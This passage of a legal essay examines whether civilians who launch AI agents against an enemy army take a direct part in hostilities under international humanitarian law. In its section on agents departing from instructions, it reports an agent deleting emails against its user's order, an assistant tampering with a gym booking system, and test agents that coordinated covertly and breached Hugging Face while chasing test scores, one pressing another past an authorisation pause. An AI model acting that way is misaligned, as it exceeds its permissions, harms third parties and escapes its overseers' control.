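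A user can move from one category to the other without changing the software. Suppose a volunteer sets up ten agents and leaves them idle in case State A needs them. This resembles lending a device to a botnet for unspecified operations, which Rodenhäuser would not count as direct participation. If the volunteer then tells one agent to stop the fuel supply to an enemy brigade, that instruction starts an operation. The classification therefore depends on the instruction to cause harm, whether or not the program was already running.

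### The case for a narrow reading

Saito and colleagues regret their result, but there is a serious argument for accepting it as law, because any wider reading would expose more civilians to lethal force. The one-step standard exists to keep most of the population outside the fighting. A civilian may need only a subscription and a one-sentence instruction to launch an agent, which takes less nerve than planting a bomb and doesn't require being at the target. As agents improve, more of these launches will be likely to harm an army, so the threshold of harm will exclude fewer people. Mačák finds that civilian involvement on the digital battlefield amounts to direct participation only in narrow circumstances.

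Mistakes would also be common. Suppose 100,000 people in State A use the same agent, and 100 of them have told it to disrupt State B's army. State B's intelligence service identifies all 100, but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, or about 100 more people. About half the people on its list have done nothing hostile. From outside, a hostile user may look the same as someone doing office work, whereas planting a roadside bomb is a visible act.

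Mistaken identity is a real danger, but a narrow reading of causation is a poor remedy for it. The narrow reading does not protect users who named a depot, and State B would make the same mistakes about them. Commanders will rarely see a user's instruction, so they could hardly apply a rule that depends on its wording. Requiring strong evidence before an attack, and presuming in cases of doubt that a person is protected, would address the danger more directly.

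The narrow reading also rewards carelessness. One user might study State B's ten depots and tell the agent to disrupt only the one that supplies no hospital. Another might tell it to disrupt the army's fuel supply by any means. Under the narrow reading, the careful user is more likely to lose protection because the instruction is more specific. A rule meant to protect civilians should not encourage users to let an agent choose among targets that civilians also depend on.

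### Tests based on foreseeability and control

Another approach is to ask whether the user could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The Guidance already does this in part, because it applies the standard of reasonably expected harm to causation as well as to the threshold. Marques defends foreseeability as a standard for states that use AI in cyber operations, because it may be impossible to establish what anyone intended when an opaque system causes harm. On this view, a state that deploys such a system without adequate testing or supervision is responsible for harm caused by the system's predictable behaviour. Tampering by an adversary would break the causal chain only if it was not reasonably foreseeable.

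State responsibility is a different question from whether an enemy may kill someone, so this standard needs adapting. Foreseeability alone would make far too many civilians direct participants, because a munitions worker can also foresee that shells will kill soldiers. It works better combined with the reading based on human decisions. A launch would then cause harm directly if nobody else on the attacker's side had to decide to go ahead and a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm.

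This combined test gives sensible results when an agent does something its user didn't expect. If a user tells an agent to delay an army's fuel, expecting it to disrupt the pumps, and it disrupts the ordering system instead, only the method is a surprise, so the harm still belongs to the user. If an outsider hijacks the agent and points it at an air-defence system, that harm belongs to the hijacker, who has made a new human decision.

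Ranking instructions by how foreseeable the harm is can reverse the order of the five levels. With the odds assumed earlier, a user who names one depot has a 1 in 20 chance of success, compared with 1 in 2 for a user who lets the agent choose the target. Harm to the army is therefore more foreseeable from the second instruction, even though it is less concrete.

Another possible test is whether the user controlled the effects, meaning what the agent could damage and how badly. This matches a common intuition that people take part in what they direct. A user who gives only an objective has little control compared with one who names one computer and one effect. But a test that required control after the launch would not count people who lay mines as direct participants. Even a test limited to control at the launch would favour the least careful users, as the narrow reading does.

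Control makes more sense as a duty for people who fight than as a condition for treating them as participants, just as a driver who takes both hands off the wheel is still driving. But control can still be useful evidence of participation. A user who watches the agent, redirects it and decides when to stop is clearly conducting the operation, so the user's case is easier to decide than the programmer's.

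### What the ICRC and states said in 2026

The ICRC has begun to address civilians' use of AI but has not settled this question. Its working paper for states, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), notes that some AI tools can now carry out complex tasks at every stage of a cyber operation, and that civilian hackers are also using AI. It urges states to reaffirm that existing IHL applies to operations involving AI, and asks them to consider whether that law gives enough protection against increasingly autonomous tools or whether further limits are needed.

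In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) said that hostilities must stay within the limits of human control, whatever weapon or technology a party uses. Someone who sends an agent into an enemy network with no means of stopping it ignores this principle, and it would be perverse to use the principle to protect them by treating the launch as something less than fighting.

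No state appears to have said publicly in 2026 whether launching an agent meets the causation requirement. Governments may have mixed interests in the question. Just Security reports that a US memo on private firms running cyber operations for the government does not exclude agentic AI. If a government called every such launch direct participation, its own contractors who launched agents would also count as direct participants, unless they belonged to its armed forces. Calling it indirect would mean accepting that enemy civilians could also launch agents and keep their protection from attack.

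### The programmer's launch at each level

The table shows how the programmer's case would come out under each reading if the instruction had been more or less specific. It assumes that each version is equally likely to succeed, that the user stops watching after the launch, and that nobody else has to approve anything. The column on foreseeable harm uses the combined test.

| Level | What the user tells the agent | Operative decisions fixed at launch (Saito and colleagues) | No further human decision | Foreseeable harm | Control over effects |
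|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the depot's dispatch computer by following a complete plan | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 2 | Stop that computer using a given type of method | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 3 | Stop that computer by any method | Contestable | Direct | Direct | Probably direct |
| 4 | Disrupt fuel distribution at that depot | Contestable | Direct | Direct | Doubtful |
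| 5 | Disrupt fuel distribution to State B's army | Indirect | Direct | Direct | Probably indirect |

The actual instruction was at Level 5, so the programmer's protection depends on which reading is correct. The better view is that the launch directly caused the brigade's delay. The programmer chose the military harm and started the operation meant to produce it, and nobody else had to decide to carry it out. The agent's choice of this depot over nine others matters no more than which truck a mine hits. But the law is unsettled, and a state that accepts Saito and colleagues' argument would have to treat the programmer as protected.

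An even vaguer instruction could lead to a different result. Suppose the programmer had told the agent only to "help State A win", and the agent had decided by itself to disrupt the depot. This instruction would also fall under Level 5, because it sets an objective without a target or method. But the agent could have followed it by raising money, translating news or writing posters, none of which would directly harm State B's army. The launch would therefore probably not meet the causation requirement unless the programmer had reason to expect a hostile operation. The user does not have to choose the depot, but must at least set the agent to work on some identifiable military harm.

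## Whether the act supports one side, and what the user must know

A person can directly harm an army without taking part in the war, for example by stealing its trucks to sell. The Guidance's third criterion, belligerent nexus, excludes such people because it requires that the act be designed to support one party by harming another. AI agents make this criterion harder to apply because they can do things their users never intended.

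### The general link to a conflict

Belligerent nexus is narrower than the general link to the conflict that makes IHL apply to an act. International criminal tribunals have found that general link where the conflict played a substantial part in a person's ability or decision to commit an act, how they committed it, or its purpose. Any one of these is enough, though Rodenhäuser notes that the tribunals urge particular care when the accused is not a combatant. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the general link is absent when a company steals designs from a competitor in the enemy state to gain a market advantage.

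An act can have the general link to the conflict as a whole but lack belligerent nexus, which is a link to the fighting between the parties. A civilian guard who tortures a captured soldier may be committing a war crime, so IHL applies. But Melzer does not count the mistreatment of prisoners as part of the hostilities, so the guard does not become a lawful target. The authorities can still arrest the guard, and anyone may use necessary force to defend the prisoner.

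Saito and colleagues summarise this criterion as harm "in support of, or to the detriment of" a party, but the Guidance requires both. With "or", the criterion would cover almost anyone who harms an army, including thieves, whether or not they support its enemy.

### Crime, protest and private violence

A ransomware gang that locks an army's logistics system and demands money could delay a brigade as much as the programmer did. If the gang acts purely for profit, its attack has no belligerent nexus, and the army's government must deal with it through law enforcement. Melzer says the same of an ordinary bank robbery in which police and hostage-takers exchange fire. He admits that gangsters and pirates often operate in a grey zone during wars. One example might be the criminal group that in 2026 offered free membership to hacktivists who would attack Israel. A gang that gives up income to encourage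 attacks on one belligerent is no longer acting only for profit, although its other extortion may still be ordinary crime.

Political protest can also harm an army without being part of the war. Rodenhäuser imagines hacktivists in State A who disrupt their own army's communications because they object to its conduct in a war against State B. State B benefits, but the hacktivists are not acting to support it. If they timed the disruption to help State B's troops advance, they would meet the criterion. Melzer similarly distinguishes refugees who happen to block a road an army needs from civilians who block it so that insurgents can withdraw.

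Rodenhäuser also excludes protest against a foreign belligerent if it is not meant to support the other side. This exclusion is harder to apply, because someone in State A who disables State B's military radios "in protest" helps State A just as a supporter would. Calling the act a protest should count for little without other evidence, such as similar operations against State A's army.

Using necessary and proportionate force against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering has no belligerent nexus either. Otherwise, victims who resisted an unlawful attack would become lawful targets. Greipl and colleagues add that people often photograph troops to warn their families or collect evidence of crimes, and that this also has no belligerent nexus.

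Violence between civilians counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it is designed to support one party in its military confrontation with another. A man in State A who wipes the computers of a firm in State B over an old debt is not taking part in the war, even if wartime disorder made the attack easier. Melzer considers this link to the war, called the belligerent nexus, most likely when the violence arises from the same political or ethnic conflict as the war and causes specifically military harm.

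### Attacking an enemy bank

Rodenhäuser finds the criterion harder to apply when hackers in State A destroy the computer systems of a private bank in State B, with the declared aim of weakening State B's economy. The operation has a clear general link to the war, because the war is the reason for it. Whether there is also a belligerent nexus depends on how closely the operation must relate to the fighting.

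The experts at the ICRC's meetings agreed almost unanimously that violence between civilians must have a sufficient link to military operations or hostilities. Acting on behalf of a party or in support of its political goals was not enough by itself, but acting specifically in support of its military operations was. Rodenhäuser therefore thinks operations unconnected to the fighting may not qualify, but might if a party uses the hackers as part of a larger military campaign. Greipl and colleagues raise the same doubt about operations that disrupt civilian government services far from the fighting.

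The better view is that an independent operation by the hackers against the bank lacks a belligerent nexus. The hackers could reasonably be said to support State A, since a weaker economy will eventually make it harder for State B to fight. But by that reasoning, a State A resident who burned down a State B citizen's shop out of patriotism would also be taking part in hostilities. The answer would probably be different if State A's army had the hackers destroy the bank's systems on the morning of an offensive, so that State B could not pay the reservists it was calling up.

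This dispute matters mainly for destructive operations, because those that only interrupt a bank's services usually fall short of the threshold of harm anyway.

### Purpose, motive and awareness

Belligerent nexus depends on an act's objective purpose, not on the person's state of mind. The ICRC's experts agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably work out a civilian's motives during an operation. Melzer's practical test is whether the conduct can reasonably be perceived, in the circumstances, as designed to support one party by directly causing the required harm to another.

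A freelance hacker whom State A pays to disable State B's radar may care only about the money, but the operation still supports State A, so it has a belligerent nexus. The ransomware gang's operation, by contrast, is designed only to extract payment, and the gang would presumably unlock the system if the army paid.

Ignoring a person's state of mind can have harsh results. Melzer accepts that children and civilians forced to take part may lose their protection from attack. He makes an exception only for people who are "totally unaware" of their role in the hostilities or who have lost all physical freedom of action. His examples are a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb, and civilians whom fighters physically force to shield them in close combat. Because such people are not really doing anything themselves, they keep their protection even though the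 operation has a belligerent nexus, and an attacker must count them when weighing likely civilian deaths.

Threats are not enough for this exception. If soldiers threaten to kill a programmer's family unless the programmer launches an agent, the programmer still carries out the launch and may become a target.

The Guidance does not address a person who only suspects something. A driver who knows about the bomb but not where it will explode is plainly aware of taking part. A driver who notices odd wiring and thinks nothing of it is careless, but still unaware of taking part. The exception should not extend to a driver who guesses the truth and avoids looking in order to deny knowing.

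### Agents that depart from their instructions

In February 2026, an agent running on the OpenClaw software deleted emails against the instructions of its user, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. According to Willison (2026), Yue's instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the session, and the agent lost the instruction.

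Saito and colleagues place this instruction at Level 5 because they consider it a goal without operational detail. But Yue also expressly forbade the agent to act, and the five levels do not record prohibitions. This omission is serious for belligerent nexus because a prohibition is good evidence of what the user did not design the agent to do.

An agent can also interfere with systems that do not belong to its user. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), describes an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got the classes but had not explicitly approved the method.

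A much larger departure happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and datasets. The agents' task was to find and exploit weaknesses in test software, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation from one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

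OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Scientific American, disagreed that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Both descriptions are partly right, because the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week later.

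If the agents had instead broken into an army's network during a war, they might have done serious military harm. The break-in would still have lacked a belligerent nexus, because it would not have been meant to help a party to the war. OpenAI was running the test to measure its models' abilities, and the agents were trying to get a good score.

The same reasoning protects an ordinary user. A courier near the front line might ask an agent to plan deliveries around road closures. If the agent breaks into State B's military network to find out which roads are closed, and this delays a convoy, the courier has still only tried to deliver parcels. Usually nobody could have expected the harm either, so the launch would not meet the threshold. But even if this type of agent is known to break into networks, the courier's act lacks belligerent nexus, because using the agent may be reckless, and perhaps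 criminal, without being support for State B's enemy.

The courier's position changes if they discover the intrusion and tell the agent to keep delaying convoys, because that instruction is a new act designed to harm State B's army. Simply leaving the agent running is harder to classify, because direct participation requires a specific act. Paying for another day's use so that the delays continue would be such an act.

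### Hijacked agents and hidden apps

A person whose agent has been hijacked is like the driver with the hidden bomb. If a translator in State A uses an agent to translate contracts, and an outsider secretly redirects it against State B's air defences, the outsider's purpose gives the operation a belligerent nexus. The translator is totally unaware of the operation and so keeps a civilian's protection.

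An agent's purpose can also change without a human hijacking it. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. A user whose agent picks up a hostile goal in this way is as unaware as the translator, even if no human chose the new goal.

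Phone apps raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Greipl and colleagues write that merely downloading or installing an app that could support DDoS operations is not direct participation, whatever the app later does in the background. Direct participation depends on how the person uses the app. Under this view, someone who installs a weather app that secretly sends traffic to an enemy army's website is clearly not a direct participant.

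The rule for people who only have an app on their phones fits less well if the app openly advertises that it will start flooding State B's military systems as soon as someone installs it. Installing the app is then also using it. A person who installs it to help State A knows what it is for, and should not be able to rely on that rule.

Volunteers may also run a tool that hides its targets, as the IT Army of Ukraine's does. They know which side they are helping but not whether the target is military or civilian. If it is military, they are not totally unaware, as the driver is, because they knowingly joined an operation against the enemy. The exception applies more plausibly if the organisers told them the tool targeted only civilian websites.

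### Whose design counts when the agent picks the target

The Guidance determines purpose from "the design of the act or operation", which normally comes from people. With an agent, the user designs the instruction, the developer designs the agent, and the agent may work out its own plan. The instruction, the agent's design and the plan can each serve a different purpose.

The agent's plan is a poor guide to belligerent nexus. An agent may disable a military computer only because the computer blocks its access to some other file. If the agent's immediate reason were decisive, a user who had told it to cripple State B's army could escape the criterion. Relying on the agent's plan would also make the courier's position depend on reasoning that the courier never saw.

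The user's instruction, read together with the circumstances, is a better guide. It shows what harm the user wanted and whom that harm was meant to help, even if the agent chose the target. It is also easier to verify than a motive, because the software may keep a record of it. But an enemy may see only the traffic that reaches its network. If that leaves doubt, it must presume that the person is protected.

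A vague instruction such as "help State A win" identifies a side but no specific harm, so the words alone do not make the launch an act designed to damage State B's army. But the circumstances can make that purpose fairly obvious, as when the user gives the instruction to an agent built for breaking into networks and connects it to a list of State B's military systems.

The agent's design matters if the developer has hidden a hostile purpose in it. For example, a developer who supports State A might secretly build an agent to damage any State B military system it comes across. Office workers who use it for spreadsheets would be like the driver who unknowingly carries a bomb, and the developer would be like the person who hid it.

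An agent can also mislead its user. If it tells the user that a server belongs to fraudsters, the user may shut the server down to stop the fraud. Even if the server actually belongs to State B's army, the user has not knowingly taken sides and should keep their protection, unless they had worked out whose server it was.

### The purpose of the programmer's launch

The programmer's instruction was to disrupt fuel distribution to State B's army, a military harm to one side of the conflict. State A was fighting that army, and the programmer lived in State A, so anyone who knew these facts would reasonably see the launch as support for State A. The programmer's motive, whether patriotism, anger or boredom, makes no difference.

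The exception for unaware people does not apply either. The programmer did not know which depot the agent would choose and had stopped watching by the time it failed, but knew from the start that the agent was supposed to obstruct an army. The programmer may not have known about the hospital's fuel deliveries, but the purpose of the operation was still to obstruct the brigade.

The launch would have no belligerent nexus if the programmer had told the agent to disrupt both armies' fuel equally in order to stop the war. That would harm State B's army just as much, but would not support State A against it. Nothing in the case suggests such a plan, so the launch has a belligerent nexus.

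The launch therefore meets all three criteria if the agent had an even chance of success and the agent's own choice of target did not break the causal link. On that view, the programmer took a direct part in hostilities, and State B could attack the programmer while that participation lasted.

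## When participation starts and stops if the agent keeps running

A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack only "for such time as" the participation lasts. If the programmer took part by launching the agent, that participation may have ended within minutes or continued until the agent stopped on Friday. No treaty defines when participation begins or ends, and the Cyber Law Toolkit calls its duration controversial.

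### Preparation, deployment and return

Participation always includes the hostile act itself. Melzer adds preparation for a specific hostile act and travel to and from the place where the person carries it out, as long as each is an integral part of the act. The preparation need not be close to the act in time or place, so loading an aircraft for the next day's attack can count. Some of the ICRC's experts wanted a stricter rule, under which preparation would expose civilians to attack only if it was recognisable and close to the act, such as loading a gun. Preparation for a cyber operation would hardly ever meet that rule, because it looks like ordinary computer use from outside.

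Deployment begins when a person physically sets out to carry out a specific operation. The return ends when the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapons and going back to other activities. Until then, Melzer treats the person as making a military withdrawal rather than surrendering. Most experts who answered a 2004 ICRC questionnaire thought the journey out should count as direct participation. They were more hesitant about the journey back, and some feared that including it would invite arbitrary and unnecessary attacks.

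A hacker working from home usually doesn't travel to or from the attack, so Melzer limits participation in such cases to the immediate execution of the act and the preparation that forms part of it. If a saboteur walks two hours to a depot, spends ten minutes disabling its dispatch system and walks two hours home, the enemy may attack the saboteur throughout those 250 minutes. If a hacker does the same damage from a bedroom, the enemy may attack the hacker only during the ten minutes it takes and any preparation. The reason for the difference is that the saboteur is still engaged in a military operation while travelling, whereas a hacker who has gone to bed is not. However, the shorter period leaves the enemy very little time to respond to the hacker.

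Preparation can lengthen that time considerably. Wallace, Reeves and Powell (2021) report in *Direct Participation in Hostilities in the Age of Cyber* that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts all counted conduct immediately before and after the hostile act as participation. Some would also count earlier and later conduct that is causally linked to the act. In their view, participation can start when a hacker explores the enemy's system for weaknesses and continue while the hacker checks whether another operation is needed.

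An agent does much of the preparation after it is launched. Someone who would once have spent two weeks studying a network may now spend five minutes writing an instruction, so both preparation and execution take the user less time. Writing the instruction counts as part of the programmer's participation, but renting the agent months earlier for office work would not.

### Civilians who return to the fighting

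Under the Guidance, civilians regain protection each time a hostile act ends and lose it again when they begin another. Lawyers call this the revolving door. The standard example is someone who farms by day and fights as a guerrilla by night. An army may attack that person only at night.

Melzer calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. A civilian who is not currently taking part poses no current military threat, and even someone who has fought several times may not fight again. Appeal judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described direct participation as potentially "intermittent and discontinuous". The prevailing view at the ICRC's meetings was that the treaties do not allow an individual civilian to lose protection continuously because of repeated acts.

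The best argument for this position is that it protects other civilians. An army that attacks people only while they commit hostile acts has the act as evidence. If it could attack them a week later, it would have to rely on old intelligence about people who now look like everyone else, and it would mistakenly attack more civilians who had taken no part.

Wallace and colleagues set out the opposing view, which the United States has adopted. On this view, the revolving door gives the part-time guerrilla an advantage over soldiers, whom the enemy may attack even while they sleep. It also endangers other civilians by making it harder to tell who has lost protection, and it encourages people to abuse the law. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, people with a pattern of direct participation remain unprotected between acts until they have permanently stopped. Schmitt would likewise let the enemy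 attack them until they clearly opt out, by withdrawing openly or staying out of the fighting for an extended period.

Cyber operations strengthen this case. Wallace and colleagues point out that a hostile act may last minutes and that the victim may not notice it until much later, so the chance to attack the hacker during the act is often only theoretical. Melzer answers that between acts, an army can still use force under the stricter rules for law enforcement and self-defence. This option is little help to State B if the hacker lives in State A and its government approves of the hacking. A volunteer could disrupt an army's supplies every night for a year without the army ever having a realistic chance to attack them lawfully.

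The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about repeated operations. Some treated each one as a separate act, so that the civilian regains protection from attack in between. Others thought this made "little operational sense" and held that the enemy may attack the civilian throughout the series. Wallace and colleagues agree with the second group, and compare such a hacker to someone holding the revolving door open.

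Whether the operations belong to one plan seems to matter more than how many there are. A hacker who plans to disrupt the same depot every night for a week, and spends the days preparing the next attempt, is carrying out one concrete operation. This fits the Guidance, which already counts preparation for a specific act as participation. But someone who joins a DDoS operation in March and another in June, each time out of anger at the news, has participated twice.

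A rule that requires people to stop permanently is hard for such volunteers to satisfy. They have no uniform to take off and no commander to release them. An enemy cannot see them delete a tool from a laptop, so it cannot tell a volunteer who quit two months ago from one who is resting.

Melzer does not extend these intervals of protection to people with a continuous combat function in an organised armed group, because otherwise groups could fight by night and be protected by day. A lone user of AI agents cannot have such a function because they belong to no group, but with enough agents they might do as much damage as a group.

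Melzer argues that armed forces must accept the revolving door as long as civilians participate in a spontaneous, unorganised or sporadic way. Someone who keeps 50 agents working against an army all year is hardly participating sporadically, so this is a difficult case for the Guidance.

### Operations with delayed effects

Some operations take effect long after anyone has worked on them. A logic bomb, for example, is harmful code that waits inside a system until a certain date or event. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that a person who uses one participates from when they start helping to plan the operation until they end their active role. The damage may therefore come after that person has regained protection from attack. A minority treated planting the code and later activating it as two separate acts.

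If a hacker plants the code in March, stays involved and activates it by hand in June, the majority view is that the hacker can lawfully be attacked throughout that period. The minority view is that the hacker can be attacked only while planting the code and while activating it. If the code activates itself and the hacker has nothing more to do with it after planting it, participation ends soon after the planting under both views.

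Marco Roscini, a professor of international law whom Wallace and colleagues cite, argues that participation should not last until the damage occurs. He sees no military necessity for attacking someone who no longer has any role in the operation, even if the hostile act continues. This reasoning is persuasive, because otherwise a person who laid a mine would remain a lawful target for however many years the mine stayed in the ground.

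Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that a civilian may lose protection when starting a time-delayed cyber operation. They add that many would limit this loss to the time when the civilian has control over the operation's deployment or effects. Most experts at the November 2025 workshop on AI cyber tools took a similar view.

Under this formula, participation cannot continue after the civilian gives up control, but a civilian who keeps some control is not necessarily still participating. Greipl and colleagues also write that a hacker who disrupts military operations will probably lose protection "only for the duration of the operation". The two statements give the same result when a person carries out the whole operation by hand, but different results when an agent continues for days after its user has lost control of it.

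Saito and colleagues argue that the time limit on direct participation cannot be applied when an autonomous agent does the work. They reason that the user's participation cannot be assessed act by act, because the agent performs the acts, or treated as continuous for the whole run, because no human conduct continues after the launch.

This argument depends on their view that the launch is not direct participation. If the launch counts, participation clearly begins then, at 09:00 on Monday in the programmer's case, and only its end is uncertain. That uncertainty has little to do with how vague the instruction was. The end is also uncertain when a user names one computer and then leaves, although Saito and colleagues think existing law can classify that launch.

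### An agent that the user could stop

Many users can stop a running agent by logging in to an account. If they choose not to, they are arguably participating for the whole run, like someone who sits with a finger on a detonator, because they decide at every moment to let the operation continue.

The comparison fits a user who stands by to redirect the agent when it meets resistance, because that person is still contributing and an attack would remove the person directing the operation. It fits poorly when the user has gone to work or fallen asleep, because direct participation consists of specific acts, and leaving an agent running is not one. Attacking this user would also achieve little, since an agent on a company's servers would keep running, and it could make things worse by killing the only person willing and able to stop the agent.

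The test should therefore be whether users exercise control over the agent, not whether they have it. When a user logs in and gives the agent a new target, the time limit can apply to that human act, contrary to what Saito and colleagues suggest. It would be absurd to treat an instruction to stop as a further act of participation, because it ends the harm to the enemy.

### An agent that nobody can stop

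A user might instead launch an agent with no means of recalling it or changing its instructions. The user's control over the operation and active role in it both end at launch. Under the limit that Greipl and colleagues describe, the user regains protection almost immediately, as someone does after laying a mine and leaving the area.

Saito and colleagues are right that no human conduct continues in this case, but that is a reason to conclude that participation was short, not that it had no beginning or end.

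A person who releases an agent that nobody can recall regains protection sooner than someone who stays to supervise an agent. This is uncomfortable because one that can't be recalled is especially dangerous to hospitals and other civilian users of the networks it enters.

### An agent that runs for months

If an agent runs for 180 days (4,320 hours) and its user spends ten minutes every morning reading its results and giving new instructions, the user spends 30 hours on the operation. Treating each session as a separate act would allow the enemy to attack the user only during those 30 hours, while treating the sessions as one operation would allow an attack at any time in the 180 days.

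The second approach is more convincing for this user, who directs the same operation every day and has never stopped taking an active part in it. It is much less convincing for someone who launched the agent in January and has ignored it since. Exposing that person to attack until July would in effect assign a continuous combat function to a civilian who belongs to no group and has nothing left to do.

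If the second user returns in May to give the agent a new military target, a new period of participation begins. Paying to keep the operation going could also start a new period, but an automatic payment the user has forgotten about should not.

### From Monday morning to Friday noon

The programmer's agent ran from Monday at 09:00 to Friday at 12:00, and the depot's dispatch system was down on Thursday from 07:00 to 16:00. It is unknown whether the programmer could have stopped the agent while it was running, so the table gives two results for the reading based on control. Control here means the power to stop the agent, and participation is assumed to last as long as that power does. The table counts from the launch and leaves out the few minutes of preparation, which count as participation under every reading.

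| Reading | When protection returns | Time without protection | Could State B attack the programmer on Thursday at noon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch only | Monday, just after 09:00 | Minutes | No |
| While control lasts, if the programmer cannot stop the agent | Monday, just after 09:00 | Minutes | No |
| While control lasts, if the programmer can stop the agent | Friday 12:00 | 99 hours | Yes |
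| Until the harm occurs | Thursday 07:00 | 70 hours | No |
| Until the agent stops | Friday 12:00 | 99 hours | Yes |

The launch-only reading favours people who can put everything into one instruction. A hacker who works by hand for three days is exposed to attack for much of that time, while a programmer who launches an agent is exposed for minutes. Under this reading, the programmer has no reason either to call the agent off or to give up the ability to do so.

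The reading based on control gives programmers a reason to give up control of a dangerous system, which a rule for protecting civilians should not do. A programmer would be exposed to attack for 99 hours if the agent had a stop button, but only for minutes if the programmer had deliberately chosen one without it. A programmer who deleted the account password at 10:00 on Monday would regain protection within an hour of the launch, even though the agent would go on to cut off fuel to both the brigade and the hospital.

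If participation ends only when the harm occurs, users of fast agents benefit, since an agent that succeeds in an hour exposes its user to attack for only that hour. The programmer would also regain protection at the moment of Thursday's failure, which may be State B's first sign that anything is wrong. Extending the period until the dispatch system recovered would add nine hours. If the agent never succeeded, participation would have no end point under this reading.

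The reading under which participation lasts until the agent stops creates the best incentives for a user who can end the run. If the programmer had recalled the agent on Wednesday at 09:00, they would have been exposed to attack for 48 hours instead of 99, and both the brigade and the hospital would have received their fuel. This reading also gives users a reason to set a time limit before the launch. State B would have 29 hours between the failure and the end of the run to find the programmer. But a user who cannot stop the agent can do nothing to regain protection.

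Incentives alone do not justify this longest reading, because the loss of protection is not a penalty for carelessness. Criminal law and duties on users can discourage people from abandoning their agents without making them targets for days. The most defensible rule is that participation covers the launch, the preparation for it and any active role the user keeps afterwards. This rule also has a drawback, since a user who stays to steer the agent away from hospitals remains exposed to attack for longer than one who leaves.

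Under this rule, the programmer's participation ended shortly after 09:00 on Monday, about 70 hours before the depot failed. State B could disable the agent on Thursday, but attacking the programmer then would be unlawful unless the programmer had resumed an active role. A state that treats the agent's whole run as the programmer's operation could instead regard the programmer as a target until noon on Friday.

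## What the user risks: attack, prosecution and war-crimes liability

A civilian who launches an agent against an enemy army may lose protection from attack for only a few minutes, but other risks last longer. The enemy may be entitled to destroy the server the agent runs on, and its courts can try the user years later. The user may also be guilty of a war crime, even if the launch was not direct participation in hostilities.

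### What an attacker must check

Before attacking anyone, an armed force must do everything feasible to verify that the person is a lawful target. For a suspected hacker, it must establish whether the person is a civilian and, if so, whether that civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Melzer adds that the force must call off an attack already under way once it becomes apparent that the person is protected.

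If doubt remains, the force must presume that the person is protected. Additional Protocol I applies this presumption to a person's civilian status, and the experts at the ICRC's meetings agreed that it also covers doubts about a civilian's conduct. A commander needs less proof than a criminal court would require. Melzer asks for as much certainty as one can reasonably achieve, given the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause. A soldier who sees someone burying a wire beside a road may have seconds to decide, but an intelligence officer who suspects a programmer in a distant city can usually check further. The possibility that a hacker's participation may soon end does not justify guessing.

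*Non-State Cyber Actors in the 12-Day War* (Corn, 2025) points out that before a planned strike on a civilian participant, attackers must confirm with current information that the person is still a lawful target, so last month's evidence may no longer justify an attack.

The attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to other civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The user's own death does not count as part of that harm, but the deaths of family and neighbours do. A missile fired at a block of flats could kill a dozen people and bring almost no military advantage. This is because a hosted agent would keep running after its user died.

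### Tracing an agent to a person

An army that finds a hostile agent in its network may see only traffic from a server. To attack the user, it must link the server to an account and the account to a person. It must then establish that this person gave a hostile instruction, is still participating, and is at a particular place. If its analysts are 90% sure of each of these five conclusions, assuming the earlier ones are right, they can be only about 59% sure (0.9⁵) that all five are right.

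Corn notes in the second part of the article that investigators of ordinary cybercrime already struggle to identify who was at the keyboard. Agents make this harder. A hosted agent runs on a company's servers, which other customers also use. Investigators can sometimes recognise hackers by patterns such as their working hours and favourite tools, but many users of the same agent will show the same patterns. Even if investigators find the right account, its owner may be innocent because somebody else has hijacked the agent.

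The hosting company's records could resolve much of this doubt, especially if they include the user's instruction. But a company in State A has little reason to hand them to State B, and a company in a third country may insist on a court order.

Hackers also leave false trails. JISS, an Israeli think tank, describes how an Iranian unit known as Pink Sandstorm broke into a company under the name Black Shadow and opened a Telegram channel to make Black Shadow look like an independent group. Such a disguise can protect state hackers, because an enemy unsure of their status must presume they are civilians. It also endangers real volunteers, whom an enemy may mistake for another state front.

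### Whether the enemy must try to capture the user

Melzer's ninth recommendation limits soldiers, even against a lawful target, to the force they need in the circumstances to achieve a legitimate military aim. Melzer gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to send targeting information to an attacking air force. The civilian is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. But if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to arrest the civilian without additional risk to themselves or bystanders, and killing would then be unnecessary.

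This recommendation remained highly controversial among the ICRC's experts. One group thought that a force may kill such a person only if it cannot capture them. Another insisted that IHL contains no duty to capture rather than kill. The two groups disagreed less than this suggests, since nobody argued that soldiers must take greater risks to save an adversary's life, or that they may kill when there is manifestly no military need.

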